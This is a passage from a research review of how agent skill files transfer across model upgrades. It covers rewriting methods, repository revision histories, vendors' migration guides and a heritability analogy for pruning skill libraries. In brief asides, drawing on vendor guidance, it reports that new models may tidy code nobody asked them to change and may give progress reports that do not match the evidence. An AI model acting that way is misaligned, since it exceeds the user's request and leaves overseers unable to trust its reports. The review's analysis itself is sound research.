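| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.0 | 57.3, 57.2 | 98% | 61.4, 62.4 | 110% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7 | 68.8, 68.1 | 91% | 72.7, 73.2 | 104% |

These figures are higher than the 63% and 68% that GPT-5.4 retained from gpt-oss-120b's library in GRASP. They also fit the researchers' explanation that lessons from many maintainers make a skill depend less on one model's mistakes. But the ratios are approximate. For DeepSeek with plain SkillOpt, a one-point error in the transferred score would change the retained gain by 16 percentage points.

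### Rewriting a skill to suit its reader

In the SkillRevise experiments, four models did better with skills revised for them than with skills revised for GPT-5.5. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, studied more closely how a skill's wording suits one model and not another. They used an existing library for ALFWorld's household tasks as the moderate version and rewrote it in concise and detailed versions. The concise version of one skill is an instruction to search every surface and container once before revisiting any. The detailed version contains six steps, an example and the exact commands.

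| Reader model | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 16.4% | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 40.7% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4% | 36.4% | 35.0% | 44.3% |

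The detailed library raised Qwen3-14B's success rate by 9.6 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 15.0. Gemma3-27B gained 22.9 points from it, while Gemma3-4B failed every task. These results are some of the clearest evidence that the same text can help one model and harm another, though many of the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

This pattern complicates Lan and colleagues' suggestion that weak models fail with a skill because it leaves out steps, since the version with the most steps did the most harm to the smallest models. According to Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B tended to solve tasks with short, direct sequences of actions without a skill, and the skills made it explore and deliberate too much. The detailed versions also add examples and warnings, so they differ from the shorter ones in content as well as length.

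The MASA method rewrites a shared skill library for one target model. It starts with a profile of that model, which lists its size, its training, the strengths its makers claim and the weaknesses it showed in a few trial runs. The target model then attempts tasks with the current skills. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, analyzes the failures and rewrites the skills, taking the profile into account.

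MASA first rewrites the general skills, which apply to every task, and keeps a new version only if it raises the score. The score is the success rate minus a penalty for actions that change nothing. MASA then searches separately for better skills for each type of task, trying several lines of revision and giving more runs to the promising ones.

The table compares the result with the original shared library and with a single rewrite, for which DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the profile but the target model made no further attempts. WebShop is the simulated shopping site.

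| Reader model | Benchmark | No skill | Shared library | Single rewrite | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 17.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 32.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | ALFWorld | 37.9% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | ALFWorld | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | WebShop | 23.0% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 4.6% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 28.6% |
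| Qwen3-14B | WebShop | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | WebShop | 6.6% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 34.6% |

MASA beat the shared library by a wide margin in nearly every row of the results, but this doesn't prove that each model needs its own library. MASA refines the shared library through hundreds or thousands of trial runs in the benchmark's own environment, and much of that refinement might have helped any model. Giving Qwen3-14B the library developed for Qwen3-32B could have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

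The single rewrites suggest that a profile helps little without trials. They improved on the shared library by 2 to 7 points on ALFWorld but mostly did slightly worse on WebShop. A further test gives better evidence that the profile helps. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate MASA's rewrites in one pass, and found that its rewrites were less useful when they withheld the profile.

Some of MASA's largest gains came from correcting a habit of writing long reasoning before each action. On WebShop, the three larger models often did this and ran out of steps. Qwen3-14B wrote long reasoning in 97% of its steps, while Qwen3-4B never did. A replacement model without this habit wouldn't need the correction.

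The four versions of one WebShop skill, for choosing a product's colour, show how far such corrections can diverge:

| Reader model | Usual mistake | Advice in its version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Guesses at similar colours | Match the exact name or leave the product |
| Qwen3-8B | Gives up on products too easily | Buy the closest colour for partial credit |
| Qwen3-14B | Spends too long on unsuitable products | Return to the search at once if there is no exact match |
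| Qwen3-32B | Misreads coded names such as "d01green" | Look for the colour word inside the option's name |

### Changing the format for each model

Some rewriting keeps the advice and changes only its layout. In *SKCC*, Ouyang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a compiler that does this without calling a model. It breaks a SKILL.md file into typed parts, such as steps and permissions, and writes them in a format for each harness. Claude Code gets XML, in which named tags surround each part. Codex gets Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) with some tags added. Gemini CLI gets Markdown with deeply nested data in a separate notation, and Kimi CLI gets ordinary Markdown.

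The researchers report that compiled skills raised the pass rate on SkillsBench tasks from 21.1% to 33.3% in Claude Code and from 35.1% to 48.7% in Kimi CLI. These experiments are weak evidence for their conclusion that models differ in their sensitivity to format, though it may be true.

The paired test for Claude covers only 22 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Compiled skills did better on seven of them and tied on 15. The average score rose by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the 0.13 rise in the headline comparison, so the two comparisons seem to use different sets of tasks. The starting score is also oddly low, given that Li and colleagues found that the same model in the same harness passed 44.5% of SkillsBench tasks with the original skills.

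Pass rates barely changed with the other two harnesses. Codex rose from 38.5% to 42.3%, which is one more task out of 26, and Gemini stayed at 22.2%.

Kimi's result is statistically stronger: of 74 tasks, 13 improved and three worsened. But Kimi's compiled skills are still in Markdown, like the originals, so a change of format can't explain the gain. The compiler also reorganises the text and inserts safety rules, such as a ten-second limit on web requests. In a separate count of 233 skills, it added at least one rule to 95% of them. Either the reorganisation or the added rules could have affected the scores.

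Ouyang and colleagues argue that the best skill format depends on the model. As evidence, they report that the Kimi versions had no significant effect when given to GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to the paper's text, all three models ran in the OpenHands harness, but the results table lists Kimi with Kimi CLI, so the harness may have differed too. They did not test Claude with the Kimi format or Kimi with the Claude format. Their claims about which format suits each model rely largely on vendors' documentation and blog posts.

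Another compiler, described in *SIGIL* (2026), turns a skill into a program that enforces the required steps and their order and leaves the model only the decisions that need judgement. A capable model can compile a skill once for several models to use. *SkillSmith* (2026) reports that compiled skills cut token use by 57% on seven SkillsBench tasks without reducing success, and that medium-sized models solved more tasks with versions compiled by a stronger model. Seven tasks are too few to support firm conclusions. *Compression, structure, and executor capability* (Xu and Wu, 2026) points out that people often shorten or restructure skills assuming that this saves money and preserves success, and that studies rarely test the assumption.

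### One skill rewritten for a stronger reader

An owner can also rewrite a skill by hand, by asking why each line is there. Suppose that the shop's old model needed these instructions, which are invented for illustration:

> 1. Read the dates as day/month/year.
> 2. Refund rows hold positive amounts, so subtract them.
> 3. Get the owner's approval before sending the totals to the accountant.
> 4. Group the rows by month and add up each group.
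> 5. Check that the monthly totals add up to the net total of the file.
> 6. Read the whole file. Do not answer from the first few rows.
> 7. Work on one month at a time, and write down its total before starting the next.

The first three lines hold local facts and rules, which even a stronger model can't work out for itself, so they should stay.

Lines 4 and 5 describe general methods. A stronger model probably doesn't need line 4. Removing line 5 is riskier, because a model may be able to check its work and still not do it, as happened when GPT-5.4-mini worked without the Vitest skill.

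Lines 6 and 7 compensate for the old model's weaknesses, namely that it stopped reading early and lost track of its totals. Line 7 could even hold the new model back, since a short program can total every month at once. The rewritten skill might therefore read:

> Read the dates as day/month/year. Refund rows hold positive amounts, so subtract them. Check that the monthly totals add up to the file's net total. Get the owner's approval before sending the totals to the accountant.

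Some lines belong to more than one group. For example, the advice to write final values in a spreadsheet instead of formulas corrected a habit of GPT-5.4's, but it is also based on the fact that Python doesn't calculate formulas. A careful rewrite would keep that fact even if the new model doesn't have the habit.

This sorting is a guess until the owner runs the new model with and without the deleted lines. The test files should include refunds, and at least one test should ask for totals that nobody has approved. Without those cases, lines 2 and 3 would also seem unnecessary from the scores. If the old model is still in use, it should keep the longer version.

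### When a rewritten skill is still the same skill

An owner who tracks a skill through a model upgrade has to decide whether the rewritten version is the old skill or a new one. At least three ways of deciding this are available, and they can give different results.

One way to judge whether two versions are the same skill is to check whether they share most of their wording. This is easy to measure and shows what the new version copied from the old, but it is a poor guide to what the skill does. If a shop's export changes and the owner replaces "subtract" with "add" in a skill's refund rule, the text is almost identical, but the skill now adds refunds instead of subtracting them.

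By function, two versions are the same skill if they apply to the same tasks and aim at the same result. The refund rule passes this test because each version produces correct monthly totals for the export in use at the time. The repaired Flask skill also passes, if the repair is correct. Applying the test takes judgement, especially when someone splits one skill into two or merges several. It can take judgement even after an automatic conversion, because a compiled skill with a ten-second limit on web requests may no longer do a job that involves a slow download.

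If skills are judged by their effect, two skills are the same when they change a model's results in the same way. The comparison has to use the same model and the same tasks. Otherwise the detailed ALFWorld library would count as two different libraries, because the same text helped Qwen3-14B and harmed Qwen3-8B. Results also have to be compared task by task, since two unrelated skills could each raise an average score by 5 points.

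For record-keeping, it seems best to treat skills that do the same job as versions of one skill. Their text then shows how one version came from another, and the owner has to measure the effect again for each model that reads them. By this standard, the four colour-matching skills are versions of one skill, although Qwen3-4B's version forbids buying a similar colour and Qwen3-8B's recommends it. Merging those two files would give both models contradictory advice.

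## Revision histories, developers' advice and users' reports

Experiments show how well a rewritten skill can perform, but not how owners maintain their skills as new models arrive. Public code repositories keep every version of a file, so researchers can see what people changed. Model developers publish advice on moving to their newer models, and some users have described which skills they kept.

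These sources seem to disagree. People revising skills in public repositories rarely mention a new model, and the rules they add help older and newer models about equally. Developers, however, warn that skills written for older models can make newer models perform worse.

### What people change in their skills

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang and colleagues sampled 7,959 SKILL.md files from a public snapshot of about 138,000. They rebuilt each file's history from its commits, the dated sets of changes that a repository stores with a short description. About 40% of the files, 3,159 skills from 856 repositories, were found to have more than one version. The researchers compared the first and last versions of the 2,608 skills for which the two differed.

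Revisions tended to come in bursts, with a median of less than three days between versions. Most skills ended up longer, but the median skill grew by only 18 words.

Between the first and last versions, 55% of the skills gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. Another 19% had changes to examples or code but not to any rule, and 14% had changes only to ordinary prose. A program sorted the lines by their form, but it missed most of the requirements and conditional instructions in a hand-checked sample, so the share with a changed rule may be higher than 55%.

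An annotator also classified 120 commits by purpose. The most common purposes were adding content (28%), adapting to a change in code or tools (20%) and correcting an error (18%).

Of the commits that revised a skill, 23.0% also changed a file that configures an agent's harness, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for Claude Code. The figure for similar commits in the same repositories was 18.5%. An owner who sees results change after an upgrade may therefore have changed the model, the skill and the harness within a few days.

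AI agents already do much of this revising. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or bot, such as a co-author line, on 37.6% of the commits that revised skills and 40.5% of other commits, so agents don't seem to do a larger share of skill revision than of other work. The true shares are probably higher, because an agent can make a commit without leaving a signature. A signature doesn't show whether the model that revised a skill is the one that will read it.

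### Why so few revisions mention a model

Only 0.4% of the commit subject lines included a model version. The annotator read 120 commits, of which five (4.2%) targeted a particular model or platform. Between the first and last versions, 3.3% of the skills gained or changed a versioned model name or a setting that selects a model.

These counts cover only the reasons that people wrote down. Suppose a new model already tests its work, so the owner deletes an instruction to run every test after each edit. The commit message might be "simplify testing section", and nothing in the repository would show that the new model prompted the change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they did not set out to measure why people revised their skills.

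One way to look for undocumented motives would be to check whether people delete more instructions in the weeks after a major model release, though a new harness version or a change in the project could explain some of the deletions.

The sample also leaves out skills that owners deleted before the snapshot. Retiring a skill is one of the most likely responses to a better model, so the study could miss many of the most relevant changes. The low figures show that people rarely record a new model as their reason for revising a skill, but not how often it was the reason.

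### What an added rule does for older and newer models

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the revisions. They selected lines that maintainers had added and that contained an instruction and the name of a command, path or identifier. For each line, Qwen 3.5-27B wrote a request that needed the instruction but didn't mention it.

A revision to one skill for organising notes added an instruction to read the project index at `knowledge/projects/_index.md`. The matching request asked the model to file a note on a marketing strategy in the correct project folder, and an answer passed only if it contained the index's path. Sixteen open-weight models each answered five times with each version of the skill. None of the 80 answers passed with the old version, and 43 of 80 passed with the new one.

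Across 300 such requests, the models followed the added rule in about 25% of answers with the old version and 66% with the new one. Every model gained between 34 and 45 percentage points. Five closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, gained between 42 and 45 points on about half of the requests.

Most of the gain came from information that the old version lacked. If the command or path was new to the skill, compliance started at 5% and rose by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model. If the old version already mentioned it, compliance started at 61% and rose by only 8 points. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

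The researchers then made 12 comparisons between older and newer models in the same family. None showed a significant difference in how much the added rule helped. Differences of more than about 8 points are unlikely given the data. The table shows the oldest and newest models in three of the families.

| Model | Release | Compliance with old version | Compliance with new version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
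| Qwen 2.5-7B | September 2024 | 25.3% | 64.9% | 39.5 points |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | February 2026 | 27.6% | 70.1% | 42.5 points |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 21.7% | 61.3% | 39.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | February 2025 | 24.9% | 62.4% | 37.5 points |
| OLMo 2-7B | November 2024 | 21.0% | 55.4% | 34.4 points |
| OLMo 3-7B | November 2025 | 23.0% | 58.5% | 35.5 points |

Compliance with the old version hardly rose from one model generation to the next. That makes sense, because a better model is no more likely than its predecessor to guess where someone keeps a project index.

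The test's design favours this kind of rule. An automatic check needs distinctive text to look for, so the researchers kept only 17% of the candidate rules and dropped those whose text was too generic. An instruction to plan before writing, for example, couldn't have been included. Prohibitions, conditional rules and permissions were also underrepresented.

The models also ran with their thinking modes off, so they couldn't reason at length before answering, as many newer models normally do. The open models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. None of the 21 models belonged to the Claude 5 or GPT-6 generations, which are the subject of the developers' strongest warnings.

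The result also contrasts with Google's test of its skill for the Gemini programming interface, in which Schmid and McDonald found the skill much more useful to the Gemini 3 series than to the 2.5 series. To use that skill, a model had to ignore what it had learned about the old software and write code for the new version. That is harder than including one path in an answer, so differences between model generations may appear only when a skill is harder to follow.

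### The same rules in working agents

An agent can include the right command in its answer without running it. Wang and colleagues therefore gave four agents 80 tasks in isolated copies of the repositories and checked whether they took the required action, such as running a command or reading a file. In the main test, the harness put the full skill in the prompt. In a second test, the agents saw only the skill's name and description and had to decide whether to open its file, as they would in most products.

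| Reader model | Name and description only | Old version | New version | Gain from revision | Gain when the agent had to open the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% | 16 points | 7 points |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% | 36 points | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% | 19 points | 19 points |

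Stale instructions in the old skills explain little of this gain. On the 62 tasks where every file and command named in the old skill still existed, the average gain was 22 points, compared with 23 points on all 80 tasks.

The quality of the finished work rose by less. People judged the results for three of the models without knowing which version of the skill the agent had used, and the share of correct results rose by an average of 10 points. For Sonnet the increase was 6 points, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement.

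Sonnet and the larger Qwen model opened the new version of the skill about equally often, in 88% and 89% of runs. Once the added rule had appeared in the output, Sonnet took the required action 88% of the time and Qwen 61%. A replacement model may therefore follow a rule much more often than the old one did, even if both open the file. The two models come from different lines, so the comparison doesn't show how much would change between successive releases.

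The average benefit in everyday work is also smaller than in these tests, because every test request needed the added rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of later commits in the area a skill covers needed the rule. If the rule has no effect on the other commits, the average gain in compliance falls from 41 points to about 10.

In a separate test of eight models, removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points. However, 55 rules added tokens without any detectable gain in at least half of the open models. The models followed 27 of these rules without being told and ignored the other 28 even when told. The researchers suggest testing the removal of the 27 and rewriting the 28, which matches the earlier distinction between internalized and uncovered skills.

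### Anthropic's two kinds of skill

Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* divides skills into two kinds by what they add. A "capability uplift" skill helps Claude do something it otherwise cannot do, or cannot do consistently. Anthropic's document-creation skills are examples. An "encoded preference" skill records how a team wants a job done when Claude can already do each part. It might list the criteria a company uses to review confidentiality agreements, for example.

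Anthropic expects preference skills to last longer than capability skills, which may become unnecessary as models improve. A preference skill stays useful only while it matches the way the team works. To check whether a capability skill is still needed, Anthropic suggests running its test tasks on the new model without the skill. If the model passes, it may have learned the skill's techniques.

This test measures the unaided score, so it has the weaknesses already described for such tests, including tasks that are too easy. It also works badly for skills that record preferences. Without the skill, a new model might review a confidentiality agreement competently but ignore one of the company's criteria. The model would pass a test of general review quality, so the test has to check the company's own criteria.

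Anthropic's division also fits local facts poorly. The shop's refund rule belongs with the capability skills under Anthropic's definition, because it isn't a preference and it helps the model do something it couldn't do reliably without the skill. But a more capable model still needs the rule, so Anthropic's prediction that capability skills become less necessary fits techniques better than local facts.

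### Advice on moving to newer Claude models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* contains the most direct warning about old skills. It says that skills developed for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. Anthropic advises owners to review old instructions and consider removing them if the model does better without them. The guide gives no figures for how often this happens or how much quality falls.

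It also describes a failure caused by old skills that ask a model to explain its internal reasoning in its answer, which was a common way of getting better results or checking the work. Fable 5 runs with safety classifiers that try to stop people from extracting its reasoning. Such an instruction can trigger a refusal, and the system may then send the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An owner could therefore pay for an upgrade but keep getting answers from the previous model because of one line in a skill. Anthropic tells developers who need to see the reasoning to read the summary that the system returns separately.

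In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic previously instructed Claude to write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. Earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, such as when complex code needed a longer explanation. In the new prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented, a judgement that older models made less well.

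Claude Code's system prompt differs from a skill library because it applies to every user's project and so has to be general, whereas a skill can hold details of one project. Anthropic also kept some of what it removed from the prompt, moving the instructions on code review and verification into separate skills and some instructions about tools into the descriptions of those tools. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much guidance the new models can do without.

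The evaluations are also Anthropic's own, and the post gives neither their scores nor their contents. Some of the old rules were meant to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files. Ordinary coding tests might rarely create the conditions for such a mistake, so removing a rule that prevents it might not change the score.

Anthropic's advice on skills is more selective than the 80% figure might suggest. The company recommends keeping opinions, knowledge and practices specific to a person, team or product, and avoiding tight constraints except in highly important areas.

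### Advice from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has given similar advice for several releases. In its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, it tells developers not to carry over every instruction from older prompts, because the detail that earlier models needed to stay on track can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical or stop it from finding a better approach. OpenAI would keep absolute rules for safety, required output and actions that must never happen. Willison (2026) quotes a companion guide that advises starting from a "fresh baseline" when moving to GPT-5.5.

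OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of the company's coding-agent tests. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and advises removing one group of instructions at a time, then repeating the same tests. It recommends keeping examples that record a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. Like Anthropic's figure, these results come from the developer and concern system prompts rather than skills.

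The guide also notes that GPT-5.6 tends to give shorter answers than GPT-5.5, so an instruction such as "Be concise", added for the older model, can make the new one's answers too brief.

One concern with GPT-6 Astra is that it follows instructions more closely. OpenAI says in *Using GPT-6* that Astra can be more sensitive to what it reads in skills, and "strongly" recommends auditing them. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make Astra stop and ask before it has finished. OpenAI suggests telling it that the user's request takes priority and asking it to quote the line that made it pause. The skill's owner could use those quotations to find the instructions that need repair.

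Shared libraries make this harder. Provencher points out in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* that contributors to one repository may use different models, and that guidance which helps Sol or Luna may constrain Astra too much. He also argues that skills written like detailed recipes used to help but can now hinder the model.

Google gives the same advice about older prompting techniques. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends simpler prompts to developers who used elaborate ones to make Gemini 2.5 reason. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* repeats the recommendation and warns that complex techniques designed for older models may lead the new ones to over-analyse. In its migration guide, however, Google Cloud expects most applications to need few changes to their prompts, but says it is hard to predict which ones without testing.

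Some of the advice is to write more. OpenAI tells developers using GPT-5.5 for coding to be explicit about tests, acceptance criteria, delegation and when to ask for help. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide suggests new instructions to stop the model from tidying code unasked and to make it check its progress reports against the evidence. New models can have weaknesses that the old ones lacked, so an owner may need to add some instructions while deleting others.

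Microsoft's *Stop overloading your skills* (2026), by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz, advises developers to first run typical tasks without the skill, using the same model and harness, and then write guidance only for what the model gets wrong or doesn't know. If a model already writes correct code for a product 90% of the time, the skill should cover the other 10%.

That should produce a short skill that works well with the model used for the test. Like SkillOpt's tested edits, it also fits the skill to that model's gaps, so the author has to repeat the test after the model is upgraded.

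### One user's account of cleaning up a library

In *The Skills I Built for Weaker Models*, Wu describes finding 174 custom skills in a Claude Code setup. According to the usage counters, 124 had never been used. Wu disabled those, which cut the list of names and descriptions from about 13,800 tokens to about 5,700. The long list had made it harder for the agent to find the skills Wu did use.

Many of the unneeded skills broke work into steps, such as outlining a paper before writing the methods and results. Wu wrote them because earlier models lost track partway through. Others enforced a writing style. Wu found that current models could keep to a style after one request and plan the work themselves, so the old procedures could make them follow a worse plan than their own.

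Wu would keep skills that check the numbers in a paper against the code that produced them, because a model can't tell whether a number is correct without checking it. Wu would also keep skills that send work to a different model for criticism, and skills that record how Wu wants changes to a repository organised.

This distinction, which came from practical use, is close to Anthropic's. But the account is weaker evidence for deleting old methods than its title suggests. If the counters are right and cover the whole period, the 124 unused skills can't have helped the weaker models either, at least not through their full instructions. Some came from packs that Wu had installed and hardly tried. The account also lists the paper-planning skill among those never called, although it later describes what happens when Wu calls it.

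Wu recommends a better test, which is to disable a skill, do the task without it and restore it if the result is worse. The post describes no such comparison for the skills it criticises. It is a useful report of what one experienced user chose to remove, but it can't show that removing the skills improved the work.

### Why old facts can remain useful when old methods don't

The repository experiment and the developers' warnings mostly concern different parts of a skill. Wang and colleagues tested added rules that name a command, path or identifier. The developers object mainly to general methods, such as a fixed order of steps, and to corrections for habits that a new model may not have. The table shows what makes each kind of content go out of date.

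| Content | Example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Local fact | The location of the project index | Someone moves the file |
| Preference | How a team divides its changes into commits | The team changes its practice |
| General method | Outline a paper before writing it | A new model plans as well or better without the instruction |
| Correction of a habit | "Be concise" | A new model is already brief |

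Replacing the model doesn't change where a file is, but the new model may already be able to apply a general method or a better one. Most of the retired skills in Ge and colleagues' training experiment were rigid sequences, which fit this pattern.

The two sets of findings also measure success differently. In the repository experiment, a higher score for a single answer means that the model followed the rule more often, not that the rule was good. A model that reliably reads the project index when told to may work through an unnecessary checklist just as reliably. If so, a model that follows instructions more closely would benefit more from useful facts but also be harmed more by outdated methods.

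This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could split a large set of skills into local facts and general methods, then give each part separately to several generations of the same model. If the explanation is right, the facts should help each generation about equally, while the methods should help newer generations less or even make their performance worse.

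When several models share a skill, Wang and colleagues advise sizing it for the smallest model that will use it. They found that the benefit of an added rule fell from 42 to 27 points when the skill filled three-quarters of a model's usable context. Provencher warns against giving the strongest model too many instructions. A short shared file of facts and preferences would follow both pieces of advice, and the owner could keep detailed procedures in a separate file for the models that still need them.

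## How far skills are heritable across models

An owner who prunes a skill library before an upgrade assumes that the skills that helped the old model most will also help the new one most. Animal breeders make a similar assumption when they choose breeding animals, and they check it with a statistic called heritability. The same statistic works for skills if it is clear what the new model is supposed to have inherited.

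### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability). He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from genes or from culture.

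The third principle should require the trait to be heritable, rather than fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage by then. Lewontin's later versions dropped the requirement that fitness be heritable.

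In a skill library, the trait of interest is the gain from a skill, and a new generation begins when the owner changes the model. A skill's fitness is the number of copies or revised versions of it that reach the next library.

Skills vary, and owners keep some and drop others. This raises the average gain only if owners tend to keep the useful skills, which they may not do without tests. GPT-5.4, for example, did no better than chance when it read pairs of skills and tried to pick the more useful one. An owner who relied on such judgements would keep or drop skills almost regardless of their gain, so the library would not improve, however heritable the skills were.

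### Heritability as a slope

Godfrey-Smith describes two measures of heritability. The first is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences, which presupposes genes or something like them. The second is the slope of a straight line fitted to offspring's values plotted against their parents' values. With a slope of 1, a parent 10 points above the parents' average has offspring about 10 points above the offspring's average. With a slope of 0, the parent's value doesn't help predict the offspring's.

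The slope can be calculated without assuming anything about how inheritance works, so it suits skills. The parent value is a skill's gain under the old model, and the offspring value is its gain under the new one.

Breeders use the slope to predict the result of selection, with what they call the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of all the parents. R is the response, the difference between the average of the chosen parents' offspring and what that average would have been without selection. The symbol h² stands for heritability itself, so its value is not squared again.

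Suppose that an owner has measured four skills under both models. The numbers are invented.

| Skill | Gain under the old model | Gain under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 15 | 8 |

To find the slope, we take each skill's distance from the average under each model. The distances are 15, 5, −5 and −15 under the old model and 4, 2, 0 and −6 under the new one. We multiply the two distances for each skill, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances under the old model:

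h² = (60 + 10 + 0 + 90) / (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) = 160 / 500 = 0.32

A difference of 10 points between two skills under the old model therefore predicts a difference of 3.2 points under the new one.

If the owner keeps only A and B, the average gain of the chosen skills under the old model is 25, so S is 10. The predicted response is 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 points. Without selection, the average under the new model would be 8, so the predicted average for the pruned library is 11.2. The actual average of A and B under the new model is 11, slightly different from the prediction because the four points don't lie exactly on a line.

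The four skills rank in the same order by gain under the new model as under the old one, and the correlation between the two sets of gains is 0.96. The slope is only 0.32 because the range of gains has shrunk from 30 points to 10, which could easily happen if the new model is stronger and has less room for improvement. The owner chose the right skills, but the choice now matters less. Keeping the best two raises the average by 10 points under the old model and by only 3 under the new one.

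### Average usefulness can change separately

The slope depends only on differences between skills, so it doesn't change if every skill becomes better or worse by the same amount. In the table, the old gains are always 30, 20, 10 and 0, while the gains under the new model vary.

| Change with the new model | New gains | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 12, 10, 8, 2 | 8 | 0.32 |
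| Every skill loses 20 points | 10, 0, −10, −20 | −5 | 1 |
| All skills become equally useful | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0 |
| The order reverses | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 | −1 |

Heritability is perfect if every skill loses 20 points, but the average skill then does harm and only A is worth keeping. If all four skills instead become equally useful, the library helps as much as before, but the owner can no longer use the old test results to choose between them.

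In the OpenSkill experiments, libraries made by three other methods raised Claude Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 4.3 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 6.3. The libraries ranked in the same order for both models, and the slope relating the two models' gains is about 1.8. This slope is only illustrative, because it comes from three libraries and the harness also changed.

Godfrey-Smith discusses an example, devised by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which selection and inheritance cancel out. Of twelve individuals, four tie as the richest and four tie as the poorest. Two of the richest have two offspring each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. The regression of offspring wealth on parental wealth has a slope of 0.74, so richer parents tend to have richer offspring. But many offspring end up poorer than their parents, and the new generation has exactly the same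 distribution of wealth as the old one. Predicting this outcome requires the regression line's intercept as well as its slope.

The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, splits the change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. In the skill example, choosing A and B raises the average from 15 to 25, so selection contributes 10 points. Moving those two skills to the new model lowers their average from 25 to 11, so transmission contributes −14 and the net change is −4. Without the pruning, the average would have dropped to 8, but an owner who saw only the fall from 15 to 11 might conclude that the pruning had failed.

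A slope calculated from a whole library also may not hold for its best skills. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, tall parents have taller offspring on average, but the tall parent with the most offspring does not have tall ones, so the average height stays the same. Similarly, the skills that help an old model most may be those that correct its own bad habits, as the Vitest skill did for GPT-5.4-mini. An owner would keep these skills first, but they would be among the most likely to lose their value under a new model.

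### The text, its effect and the rewritten skill

An unedited skill passes to the new model word for word, so any property of its text, such as its length or number of rules, has a slope of exactly 1. The same is true of any copied file, so an owner can't use this slope to predict whether the skill will work with the new model.

A skill's effect on performance depends on the agent using it as well as on its text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a similar distinction in biology between replicators, which produce copies of themselves, and interactors, which interact with their environment as single units and so determine which replicators spread. In a skill library, the text is like a replicator because people copy it, and the agent using it is like an interactor because it succeeds or fails at a task.

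Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, discuss the comparison of a lasagne recipe to a genotype and the dish to a phenotype. They note that the comparison is limited because people often have no recipe and try to reproduce a dish they tasted at a friend's house. Both situations occur with skills when a new model, like a new cook, takes over. Copying a SKILL.md file passes on the recipe, while extracting a new skill from the old model's trajectories is more like working from the taste.

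When the new model rewrites the skill, both the text and the reader change. Suppose that skill A, with a gain of 30 points under the old model and 12 under the new one, gains 18 after the new model has revised it. The total change is −12 points, of which the new reader accounts for −18 and the revision for +6. An owner can separate them only by testing the old text with the new model before replacing it. (This assumes that the revision still does the same job, so that it counts as a version of the old skill.)

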